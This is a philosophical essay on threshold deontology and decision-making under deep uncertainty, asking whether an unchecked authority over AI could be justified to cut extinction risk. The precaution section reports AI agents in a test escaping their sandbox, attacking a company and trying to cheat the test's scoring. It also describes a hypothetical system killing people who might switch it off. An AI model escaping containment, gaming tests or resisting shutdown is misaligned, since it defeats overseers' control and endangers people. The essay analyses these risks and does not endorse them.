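In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a risk threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance, though critics call such thresholds arbitrary. The principle rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. In his example, someone has a ticket to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house. The outcomes, from best to worst, are keeping a promise, going to the game without having promised, painting without having promised, and breaking a promise.

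If the chance that he promised is 50 percent, painting dominates. It has a 50 percent chance of the best outcome, which the game cannot produce, and for each lesser outcome it is at least as likely as the game to turn out that well or better. If the chance is 49 percent, neither option dominates, because the game has a 51 percent chance of an outcome at least as good as a free afternoon at the game, while painting has a 49 percent chance. The threshold is one half in this simple case, and it can fall when he is also unsure whether he would enjoy the game. Tarsney admits that one half is too lenient for a judge deciding whether to punish someone who may be innocent. He regards it as a minimum standard, to which deontologists may add others.

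The same test applies to the example authority. Suppose survival without a master ranks first, survival with one second and extinction last. Refusing the authority gives a 95 percent chance of survival without a master. Creating it rules out that outcome but raises the overall chance of survival to 96 percent. Neither option dominates, so the principle does not settle the choice. It supports refusal only for someone who ranks every outcome with a master below every outcome without one, including extinction. Such a person is already an absolutist, who would refuse the authority whatever the probabilities were.

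Tarsney responds to the two-skier case by arguing that deontologists should judge each choice separately and not judge combinations of choices. The marksman may shoot each skier, so she may shoot both. She may even do so with one bullet, because she could still have shot either of them alone. He concedes the awkward result that if her only options were to shoot both with one bullet or to shoot neither, she could not shoot, because she would face a single choice with a 15 percent risk.

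His approach would mean refusing each of the three authorities. Diplomats could not get around the floor by combining them in one treaty if they could also have written three separate ones. But if states would sign only the combined treaty, there would be a single choice to weigh against an 11.5 percent risk of extinction, and the floor would permit it. Whether people end up with a master would then depend on the negotiations.

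Tarsney argues that absolutists must accept some unwelcome result of this kind. If they allow one person to take a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten, it is hard to forbid a thousand people from doing the same, or one person from doing it a thousand times, or one person from taking all thousand risks at once by pressing a button. On average, a thousand such risks would kill ten innocent people and save 10,000. It then seems odd to forbid the same act when exactly ten are certain to die. Accepting every step means giving up absolutism, and Tarsney thinks the least bad place to stop is to allow the thousand separate choices but forbid the single button press.

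### Whether to multiply at all

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues against the assumption that moral theories must handle risk by multiplying probabilities by values. He imagines a driver who is taking food to famine victims and can save days by crossing farmland where children may be playing out of sight. The driver must not cross if children are likely to be there. At harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children away, he plausibly must cross, and a worse famine cannot weaken that duty.

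Tenenbaum agrees that probability matters in all these cases, but he denies that they show anyone multiplying probabilities by the value of outcomes. Multiplying makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of something as possible, such as an investor comparing expected returns. People who obey a constraint against killing are not trying to minimise the amount of killing. In his view, risk changes which act a person is able to do. If officials knew that the authority would work, they could save humanity by dominating people. If it has only a one in a hundred chance of working, they can only dominate people in the hope of saving humanity, and a principle that permits the first act may not permit the second.

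This is a good objection to treating a constraint as a quantity, but it is a weaker objection to counting the averted deaths. Threshold deontologists already let the number of people saved affect whether a constraint holds, and concern for those people does aim to reduce harm. Someone who would create the authority if it were certain to save 80 million people has to explain why a one percent chance of saving eight billion is not enough. Tenenbaum's argument shows that there could be an explanation, but it doesn't give one for this case.

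In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach keeps probabilities but changes the values they apply to. He proves that a fixed limit on the riskiness of single acts cannot meet all the conditions that critics reasonably impose. Such a limit can give different verdicts on the same risks depending on whether they are described together or separately. It also treats two acts alike when both exceed the limit, even if one is clearly less wrong.

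Two other rules pass Lee-Stronach's tests. One ranks doing right strictly above doing good, so that good results only break ties. It would never permit the example authority, and it harshly implies that the slightest chance of avoiding a wrong outweighs any amount of certain good. The other rule limits the value of good that someone achieves by doing wrong. Each further benefit counts for less, and the total never reaches the value of avoiding the wrong. Lee-Stronach justifies this limit by arguing that the moral worth of helping people depends partly on how one does it, so making a society happy by torturing a child has little or no moral worth, however happy people become.

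His limit makes the constraint absolute when the wrong is certain, but a threshold deontologist can set the limit higher. Suppose the wrong of dominating everyone counts as 10, and the good that comes from dominating them can never count for more than 100. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth at most 1, so it cannot justify the authority, however large the population. Only a cut of more than ten points could justify it. This requirement resembles the 10 percent floor, but it applies to the risk reduction instead of the original risk, and it has no sudden jump.

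It is hard to explain why lives should count for less as their number grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether saving one person matters less because someone has already saved two others. It also reports that, close to an upper limit on the value of saving lives, even a slightly better chance of saving some large number of people is worth more than any increase in the number saved.

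### Tiny chances of vast harm

Without a limit, very small probabilities can outweigh everything else. The expected-deaths rule forbade overriding the constraint for a risk reduction of one in 10,000 because only eight billion lives were at stake. If the quadrillion future lives that Greaves and MacAskill considered also count, a reduction of one in 100 million is enough to reach T. Almost any official could sincerely claim that much for almost any power, including the power to torture. If even that claim were too high, a larger estimate of the number of future lives would still reach T, so a constraint with a finite threshold would protect nobody.

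Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the willingness to follow such reasoning wherever it leads. Barrington illustrates it with Nick Bostrom's story of a mugger who has no weapon and asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to repay him with magic. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger raises the offer to 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal decides only by multiplying the payoff by its probability, he hands over the wallet.

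Barrington shows that the obvious remedy, treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, causes other problems besides the one with Boris and Doris. A doctor who ignores risks below one in 500,000 will see no difference between a vaccine that kills one patient in 100 million and one that kills one in a million. A driver who ignores the small chance of hitting someone will be just as willing to drive a car that would set off every nuclear weapon in the world if it hit anyone. Someone who ignores a one in 365 chance that his housemate is at home will turn down a bet that would cost him a penny if the housemate is out and pay him a billion dollars if the housemate is in.

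A defender of the 10 percent floor can avoid the last problem by applying the floor only to decisions about breaking constraints. Governments could then spend money to reduce a 5 percent risk of extinction, even though they could not dominate anyone to reduce it. But the defender would still be ignoring the size of the harm, as the driver does. Neither a 5 percent risk of losing a million people nor a 5 percent risk of extinction would justify breaking the constraint.

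There is also a direct argument for taking tiny chances seriously, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose someone can either give a benefit to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one in a million chance of giving all of them a slightly larger one. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way but would get more if the gamble succeeded, so the gamble gives everybody a better prospect, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The same argument applies to larger populations, so the chance of success can be as small as anyone likes.

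That argument works because it is made from each person's point of view, and the same approach limits what tiny chances can justify when the people protected are also the people dominated. With a multiple of 100, the sliding scale lets a one-percentage-point cut in risk justify only domination less than a ten-thousandth as bad as killing. For a cut of one in 100 million, the limit falls to one ten-billionth, however large the population. Vast numbers can therefore overcome a fixed threshold much more easily than a sliding scale.

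The exception, as before, is a temporary authority that protects future people whom it would never dominate. If a quadrillion future lives count fully, a one in 10,000 risk reduction would permit temporarily dominating everyone now alive, provided this was at most an eighth as bad as killing them. A threshold deontologist who finds this unacceptable has to give future lives less weight against a constraint, or cap their combined weight.

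A small probability does not excuse the people who create the danger. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone who picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet, and fires it at a sleeping stranger for fun. If the guns have six chambers, the risk is one in 600,000. Smith thinks others may still use force to stop him, but not to stop a neighbour from making toast, which also carries a tiny risk of a fatal fire. A training run with a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would be sixty times as dangerous to each person as that revolver. Its developer might have better reasons than fun, but even at these odds, the case for stopping dangerous runs seems to hold without appeal to a threshold.

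## Setting a threshold when the probabilities are disputed

The example authority was easy to assess when everyone agreed that it would cut the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 4 percent. But researchers' estimates of the risk from AI run from zero to well over half, and nobody has a method for showing which is right. This is deep uncertainty, meaning that informed people cannot agree on, or justify, a single set of probabilities. An official deciding whether to create the authority cannot work out the odds the way a roulette player can.

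The philosopher Hilary Greaves, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Someone choosing which hand to pick up a pen with has no evidence about which choice will lead to more typhoons over the next thousand years, and can reasonably treat the two as equally likely to do so. In harder cases, such as AI, there is evidence on each side and nobody knows how to weigh it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers, describes a field divided over whether AI that builds better AI could set off runaway growth in capabilities. Researchers therefore disagree about how the technology will develop even before they estimate the probability of extinction.

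### How likely researchers think extinction is

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. The 1,321 who were asked and answered how likely AI was to eventually cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power for humanity, gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of their answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

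The newest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes how the surveyors emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the surveyors removed people they had invited by mistake. On the same question, the median doubled to 10 percent and the mean rose to 18.3 percent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 percent put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more.

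The surveyors think their sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Some of these insiders give much higher figures. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former staff of those companies in 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at no less than 10 percent, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, compared it to a coin toss. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that most of those who agreed had something to say.

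Estimates can vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5 percent when asked a similar question before the event began. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate prediction records, are much less worried. An earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced an estimate of about 3 percent for extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and Kauk notes that its superforecasters and domain experts differed roughly tenfold.

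In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity by considering four ways humanity might survive. Scientists might never manage to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, or humanity might ban it. If someone does build it, its goals might lead it to leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that meant to destroy them. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

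| Chance that each safeguard works | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 50 percent | 6.25 percent |
| 10 percent | 65.61 percent |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of nine on each safeguard and more than 6,000 on the result. The three philosophers think the first row is too optimistic because each safeguard faces serious obstacles. A ban, for example, needs worldwide agreement, even though each country would gain by continuing.

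### Estimates of the wrong quantity

None of these figures is quite what a threshold requires. Most of them combine extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive, while the harm threshold T counts deaths. Newspapers have tended to miss this distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines from January 2024 announcing a 5 percent chance that AI "could wipe out humanity". Cappelen and colleagues also use "destroyed" loosely, to include a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy over the next few thousand years.

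More seriously, the surveys measure opinions about how large the risk is, whereas the case for the authority depends on how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose, in the model with four safeguards, that the authority halves the chance that a ban on dangerous AI fails and changes nothing else, which halves the total risk. If destruction always meant the death of eight billion people, this would avert 400,000 expected deaths by the estimates of the person in the first row of the table and about 2.6 billion by those of the person in the last. They could agree on how much the authority would reduce a ban's chance of failure and still disagree about whether the authority was worth 10 million lives.

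### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Engineers can estimate how often dams fail because dams have failed before and engineers understand concrete. But humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody has a tested theory of how a machine far more capable than people would behave. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) notes that data on unprecedented risks can be scarce or unreliable. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on extinction either, because nobody would survive an extinction to check it.

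Small changes in wording also produce very different answers. In the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports, researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The previous survey had a similar gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys, along with the possible over-representation of enthusiasts for the field. If experts' dates can move by half a century when the question changes slightly, it is hard to see why their probability estimates should decide whether everyone is put under a master.

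To test for such effects, AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of the extinction question, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023, all three versions produced medians of 5 or 10 percent, so the result does not depend on one wording. But people can agree by repeating each other, so this doesn't show that the respondents are well informed. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and 90 percent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He thinks they were probably echoing their training data, including published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations cited surveys, experts or forecasters.

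A better answer is that governments have to choose anyway. A government that rejects the authority because the estimates are unreliable acts as it would if it knew the benefit was below T. Unreliable estimates are not a reason to think the risk is low. The critics are right that nobody should treat 10 percent as a measurement, so officials cannot use the simple calculation for a single agreed probability. They still need some way to act on a range.

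### From 80,000 lives to 800 million

Suppose that informed people think the authority would cut the risk of extinction by between 0.001 and 10 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the authority would avert between 80,000 and 800 million expected deaths. The threshold T is still 10 million, which requires a cut of 0.125 points, so it lies inside the range.

A common way to represent this is to keep the whole set of probabilities instead of choosing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three views about how to act on such a set. The first is that when the probabilities do not settle which option is better, there is no fact about which one people ought to choose. The second is that people may choose any option that comes out best on at least one probability in the set. Officials may then create the authority, because some estimates put the benefit above T, and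 may also refuse to, because others put it below. The encyclopedia reports the worry that this permits almost anything. It would especially weaken a constraint, which would lapse whenever one informed person thought that breaking it would save enough lives. The third view includes rules that give a definite answer, usually by being cautious, and the rules below are attempts to find one that a threshold deontologist could accept.

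### Averaging

An official might average the estimates of two equally respected forecasters, one at each end of the range, but the verdict would depend on the type of average. The arithmetic mean of 80,000 and 800 million is about 400 million, which is 40 times T, so the authority is permissible. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, is 8 million, which is below T, so the authority is impermissible.

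The arithmetic mean treats the two forecasters as equally likely to be right, which fits the expected-deaths rule. The geometric mean is halfway between the two estimates when the distance is measured in factors of ten, which makes sense if forecasters are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. With more than two forecasters, officials might also use the median, the middle estimate.

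| Method | One forecaster at each end | Nine at the low end, one at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 400 million, permits | 80 million, permits |
| Geometric mean | 8 million, forbids | About 200,000, forbids |
| Median | 400 million, permits | 80,000, forbids |

The arithmetic mean gives alarming forecasts great influence. An official using it would have to create the authority even after giving the higher estimate only a one in 80 chance of being right. The geometric mean gives dismissive forecasts similar influence, because a single forecaster who expects no reduction brings the mean to zero, whatever the others think. The gap between the mean and the median in both surveys suggests that real estimates are skewed enough for the choice to matter.

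T is also in dispute, and an official could try to average over moral theories too, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, considers this method for pandemic lockdowns. In his invented example, a full lockdown scores 31 points and the alternatives 26 each, after weighting utilitarian, social justice and libertarian theories. He objects that there is no common scale for adding up scores from different theories, and that the total gives citizens no moral reason for the decision. The second objection seems decisive for domination, because someone who must live under a master deserves a moral reason for it, which a score does not provide.

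### Planning for the worst

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not favour the authority unless the authority is certain to work, even though the rule seems well suited to extinction. Otherwise, the worst outcome is extinction with or without the authority, and with it people would also have spent their last years under a master. Anyone who applies maximin and thinks this makes extinction even slightly worse must refuse the authority, however much it would reduce the risk.

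A version that takes probabilities into account compares the worst estimate for each option. Suppose the hopeful forecaster thinks the authority would cut the risk from 0.01 to 0.009 percent, and the gloomy one thinks it would cut the risk from 50 to 40 percent. The worst estimate is 50 percent without the authority and 40 percent with it, so under this rule officials should create it, and the hopeful forecaster has no influence on the result. But suppose a third forecaster thinks the authority would drive research into secret laboratories and raise the risk from 30 to 60 percent. The worst estimate with the authority is now 60 percent, so officials should refuse. The rule always rejects the option with the most frightening forecast, which gives each side a reason to look for frightening forecasts about the option it opposes.

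### Precaution and credible mechanisms

Many environmental laws rely on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not delay preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when the harm might be irreversible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. Their argument applies even if people disagree about the probability of extinction, as long as they agree that it is not zero.

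That requirement is too easy to meet, since hardly any risk is exactly zero, and even Pascal's mugger could meet it. A usable version would require a credible mechanism, meaning an explanation of how the disaster would happen that survives informed criticism. A mechanism is more credible when each step follows from the one before, people have seen some of the steps happen, and experts with no stake in the outcome take it seriously.

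By this standard, extinction from AI is a credible risk, though parts of the mechanism remain speculative. In what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, a very capable system pursues an apparently harmless goal, such as making paperclips, and kills people because they might switch it off or because it wants the resources they use. People have seen something like the early steps. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania reports that, according to outside investigators, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat it. The agents were pursuing a narrow goal in a way nobody wanted, but nobody has seen the later steps, in which such a system becomes able to kill everyone and does so.

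Expert opinion also supports taking the mechanism seriously. Leading researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which puts the risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small poll from that October, which asked 103 researchers whether self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years. Thirty percent called this very plausible, 33 percent somewhat plausible and 8 percent not at all plausible. None of these judgements includes a probability, but a precautionary rule can be applied without one.

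The proposed remedy would also have to interrupt the mechanism. Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one, in which cyberattacks, disinformation, surveillance and loss of trust gradually weaken societies until a modest shock causes irreversible collapse. The accumulative hypothesis is also credible, but much of the damage could come from AI systems already in use, and a body that licenses large training runs would do little about those systems.

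Even a credible mechanism does not settle the threshold, T. The mechanism is equally credible whether the authority would avert 80,000 deaths or 800 million, so a rule that requires only credibility would permit the authority in both cases and make T irrelevant. If officials add T back, they need the disputed probabilities again. If Druzin and colleagues are right, they establish only a duty to regulate, which states could fulfil with inspectors who answer to courts.

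### Whether precaution also counts against the authority

Opponents can also describe credible mechanisms. Officials whom nobody can remove might use their control of the technology to help one government or faction dominate the rest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists judged the centralisation of power more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk. However, they counted events much less severe than extinction as catastrophic, including those that kill more than a million people or cost more than 100 billion dollars. They were also rating the concentration of power through AI in general, which AI companies could bring about without any central authority. A central authority might even prevent it.

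Evidence about authoritarian government is ambiguous in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see a roughly 25 percent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This forecast is a reason to slow AI down, but also a reason to worry about who would appoint the authority's officials in 2040.

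The authority could also make extinction more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Without a disaster, nobody bans the research, and some years later a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. If accidents persuade people to accept a ban, preventing small ones may be dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who takes this seriously may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after accidents to licensing them beforehand. This argument is weaker against the example authority than against most licensing bodies, because the authority could order a halt without waiting for an accident if its officials recognised the danger.

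Suppose that effects like these would add two percentage points to the risk of extinction. The authority's net effect would then range from raising the risk by about two points to cutting it by eight, or from 160 million expected deaths caused to 640 million averted. The arithmetic mean, 240 million averted, is well above T. The geometric mean no longer works because some of the numbers are negative. Someone who takes precautions against every credible disaster would have to avoid both creating the authority and doing without it.

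The founders can design the authority to be less dangerous, for instance by letting courts overrule it or by making it possible to abolish. If the danger from AI turns out to be small, people can also lift a reversible ban, whereas nobody can undo extinction. So precaution favours halting dangerous training, but also placing checks on whoever halts it. It favours the example authority only if those checks would make the halt ineffective.

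### Doing well enough across the range

Robust satisficing means deciding what result would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of plausible assumptions. Planners use rules of this kind for problems like flood defence, where they can't agree on a forecast.

The authority's result is good enough if it averts more than 10 million expected deaths, which requires cutting the risk by more than 0.125 percentage points. Nearly 99 percent of the range from 0.001 to 10 points lies above that figure on a linear scale, but slightly less than half does on a logarithmic scale. The authority therefore looks very robust on the first scale and doubtful on the second, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either, which is the same disagreement as the one between the two averages.

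Comparing the authority with the inspection agency gives a clearer result. The agency, which answers to courts, had a 5 percent chance of escaping their control, so under the expected-deaths rule it needed to avert only 500,000 deaths. Suppose it would cut the risk by only a tenth as much as the authority. It would still meet its threshold whenever the authority's cut would be more than 0.0625 points, while the authority itself needs a cut of more than 0.125. So on either scale, the agency passes whenever the authority does, and in some other cases too. This holds as long as the agency is more than a twentieth as effective as the authority.

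The result depends on the 5 percent figure, which is no easier to establish than the risk of extinction. If the agency were certain to escape its checks eventually, it would have no advantage. Passing the test more often also doesn't mean saving more lives, and a supporter of the authority could point out that it might avert hundreds of millions more expected deaths than the agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the broader doubt that people may be as ignorant about which decision procedures work well as they are about the outcomes. Planners don't get the repeated feedback about extinction that they get about floods.

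### Risks that regulators already tolerate

Societies already decide how much danger a factory or a power station may impose on its neighbours, so officials might apply the same standards to AI. IDM notes that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and normally require action to reduce it.

A regulator might forbid every industry from exposing members of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year. If the chance of extinction from AI this century is 3 percent, spread evenly over the remaining years, each person's risk is about four in 10,000 a year, which is over the limit. If the chance is a tenth of that, as the least worried forecasters think, the risk is within the limit. A regulator that borrows an existing limit doesn't have to invent one, but it still has to decide which probability to use.

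The limit also wouldn't justify giving the authority unchecked power, as its supporters need it to. A regulator that finds a reactor too dangerous closes it, but doesn't gain unchecked power over everyone who lives nearby.

Numerical limits also omit things that people reasonably care about, such as whether they take a risk voluntarily and who benefits, both of which van de Poel mentions. He also lists rival principles of acceptable risk. One, from Maheshwari and Nyholm, is that imposing a risk is acceptable only if it does not give the imposer arbitrary power over the safe options open to other people. A developer that could gamble with everyone's life at its own discretion would fail this test, even if its gamble were within the numerical limit. The example authority has a similar problem because it has arbitrary power over which gambles are allowed.

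### Who has to prove it

If nobody can establish the probabilities, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. Defenders of the constraint can say that anyone who wants to break it must show that the benefit exceeds T. Because estimates fall on both sides of T, supporters of the authority could not show this, and the authority would be forbidden. The supporters can reply that anyone who wants to leave AI unregulated must show that it is safe, which nobody can do either.

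Cappelen and colleagues want to put the burden on people who dismiss the danger to explain how humanity will survive. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that science or a ban will stop extremely powerful AI, and who puts the risk of destruction below 5 percent, must be more than 90 percent confident that friendly goals or reliable oversight would save humanity if such AI were built. This exercise can expose complacency, but it provides no evidence that the risk is high, and a doubter who can't give a probability for each of these four routes to survival may still be right.

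It seems fairer to require each party to justify its own act than to put the burden of proof on one side, which looks like choosing the conclusion in advance. A company that wants to do a training run that might kill everyone has to show that the run is safe enough, just as a man must make sure a revolver isn't loaded before he points it at anyone. People who want unchecked power over everyone else have to show that they need it. These requirements are compatible. If neither can be met, the dangerous run should not go ahead and the authority should not exist, and governments should stop the run by means that the people they govern can control. Whether only an unchecked authority could stop the run is a question about how institutions behave, and people can look for evidence about that without knowing the probability of extinction.

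## How a threshold lets evidence back into the argument

Among people who oppose the example authority because nobody should hold unchecked power, only absolutists can avoid arguing about AI forecasts altogether. Threshold deontologists can set aside forecasts of small benefits, but when someone predicts a catastrophe large enough to lift the constraint, they have to ask whether the prediction is right. People who treat non-domination as a goal, and want as little domination as possible, have to consider the evidence from the start.

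Suppose that evidence about the example authority could be weak, moderate or strong, with the invented figures below. The threshold T is still 10 million lives, so the authority has to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. People who want the least domination care instead about the chance that a superintelligence will take permanent control of everyone without killing them. Suppose that life under the authority counts as one unit of domination and permanent control by a superintelligence counts as ten.

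| | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of extinction | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| Expected deaths averted | 800,000 | 8 million | 80 million |
| Cut in the chance of permanent control by a superintelligence | 2 points | 12 points | 30 points |
| Absolutist | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Threshold deontologist | Refuse | Refuse | Permit |
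| Someone who wants the least domination | Refuse, because domination rises by 0.8 units | Accept, because it falls by 0.2 units | Accept, because it falls by 2 units |

When the evidence goes from weak to moderate, the expected number of deaths averted rises tenfold, but the threshold deontologist's answer stays the same. Someone who wants to minimize domination has already changed their answer. Their objection was never independent of outcomes, because it always depended on a forecast of who or what would end up dominating people.

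Even absolutists respond to evidence about whether the authority dominates anyone. If they learned that courts could overrule it and that voters could remove its officials, they might drop their objection. But evidence about how many lives it would save makes no difference to them.

### Reasons that exclude other reasons

It may seem odd that eight million expected deaths leave the threshold deontologist's answer unchanged when slightly more than ten million would reverse it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act for certain other reasons, may explain this. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch. Being a bit tired and being invited to a delicious brunch by her neighbour are good reasons to skip lunch, but the promise excludes them, so she shouldn't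 break it for those reasons. The promise does not exclude an elderly relative's urgent need for help, and that need may defeat the promise.

A republican could understand the ban on domination in the same way. It would exclude reasons for central control that fall below the threshold, such as cheaper inspections or a small gain in safety, but not the prevention of extinction.

Reasons still exist when they are excluded from a decision. In another of Heuer's examples, a parent has promised to choose a school by considering only the child's interests, and the best school is expensive and far away. The parent keeps the promise, but the fees and the long commute are still real burdens. In the same way, people who refuse the authority when it would avert eight million expected deaths still have a strong reason to prevent those deaths by any means that the constraint allows.

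Michael Moore thinks exclusionary reasons are the wrong account of moral constraints. Moore (2023) points out in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz meant exclusionary reasons to limit people's motives, whereas a constraint against torture is about what people do. An official who refuses to torture anyone obeys the constraint whatever her motives are. Moore thinks most people who believe in constraints hold a stronger view, that the excluded benefits stop counting towards whether an act is right. He rejects this too, because if the lives an act would save counted for nothing below the threshold, it would be hard to explain how they could add up to enough to cross it.

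Moore prefers the image of a dam, which Raz suggested when they taught a seminar together. All the water behind the dam raises the level, even before any spills over. On this view, evidence of lives saved always counts in favour of the authority, but below the threshold the wrong of domination outweighs it.

The dam analogy fits extinction better than the lunch analogy does. It makes sense for a promise to exclude a pleasant brunch as a reason for breaking it but not a relative's emergency, because those are different kinds of reason. But expected deaths just below T are the same kind of reason as those just above it.

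The two accounts give the same verdicts, and both require a threshold deontologist to pay some attention to the evidence. Someone who has promised to go to lunch can ignore the brunch, but she shouldn't ignore a phone call from her relative. Moore thinks Anscombe's rule against even considering a breach of a constraint could be useful at most for children and other beginners.

### What the threshold deontologist concedes

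A threshold deontologist can no longer dismiss a prediction of extinction as irrelevant. But she can still refuse to trade freedom for benefits smaller than averting a catastrophe, while a consequentialist would accept that trade if the benefits were large enough. Their disagreement is therefore about more than numbers, though a consequentialist may feel that accepting a threshold concedes the whole argument.

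Nor does she have to accept every policy that somebody proposes to avert a catastrophe. Moore holds that when "all of humanity" would otherwise be lost, morality requires people to break the constraint, even if that means torturing an innocent child to death. But he is describing a case in which breaking the constraint is what saves humanity. To show that the example authority is such a case, its supporters have to establish four facts:

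- AI development is really likely enough to cause extinction to justify such a measure.
- Central control would make extinction less likely.
- No less dominating measure would work nearly as well.
- The new dangers that the authority creates would not cancel out the benefit.

Even when everyone agrees that the danger is great, the result can depend on what less dominating measures would achieve. Suppose the authority would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which averts 80 million expected deaths, or eight times T. If an inspection agency that answers to courts would cut the risk by 0.9 points, the authority would avert only eight million more expected deaths than the agency. That is below T, so the constraint still forbids the authority. If the agency would cut the risk by only half a point, the authority would avert 40 million more, and the constraint would no longer forbid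 it. The objection therefore holds only if the agency would cut the risk by at least 0.875 points.

New dangers, such as research moving into secret laboratories, reduce the benefit in the same way. T would leave out some of these dangers, such as a permanent tyranny, which might not kill anyone.

### Executions that deter murder

The death penalty gives an example of someone accepting a threshold but rejecting the policy that others use it to defend. Two American legal scholars, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), considered studies that reported that executions deter many murders. They did not vouch for the studies, but argued that if the findings were right, or even had a significant chance of being right, governments would have a duty to execute murderers, and deontologists should agree. Deontologists often treat killing as worse than failing to prevent a death. Sunstein and Vermeule replied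 that a government cannot rely on this distinction, because it is as responsible for the murders its laws fail to prevent as for the executions it carries out.

Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, answers that the government's special duties to prevent murder do not make failing to deter a murder morally equivalent to carrying out an execution. An execution is a purposeful killing. It is also a punishment, and it can be unjust in ways that other killings are not. Accepting a threshold therefore does not commit anyone to capital punishment, even if researchers prove that it deters murder.

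Steiker adds that Sunstein and Vermeule, by their own reasoning, cannot explain why a government should not also harm murderers' innocent relatives if that would deter enough murders. *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply, objects that the same logic would justify other injustices by the state.

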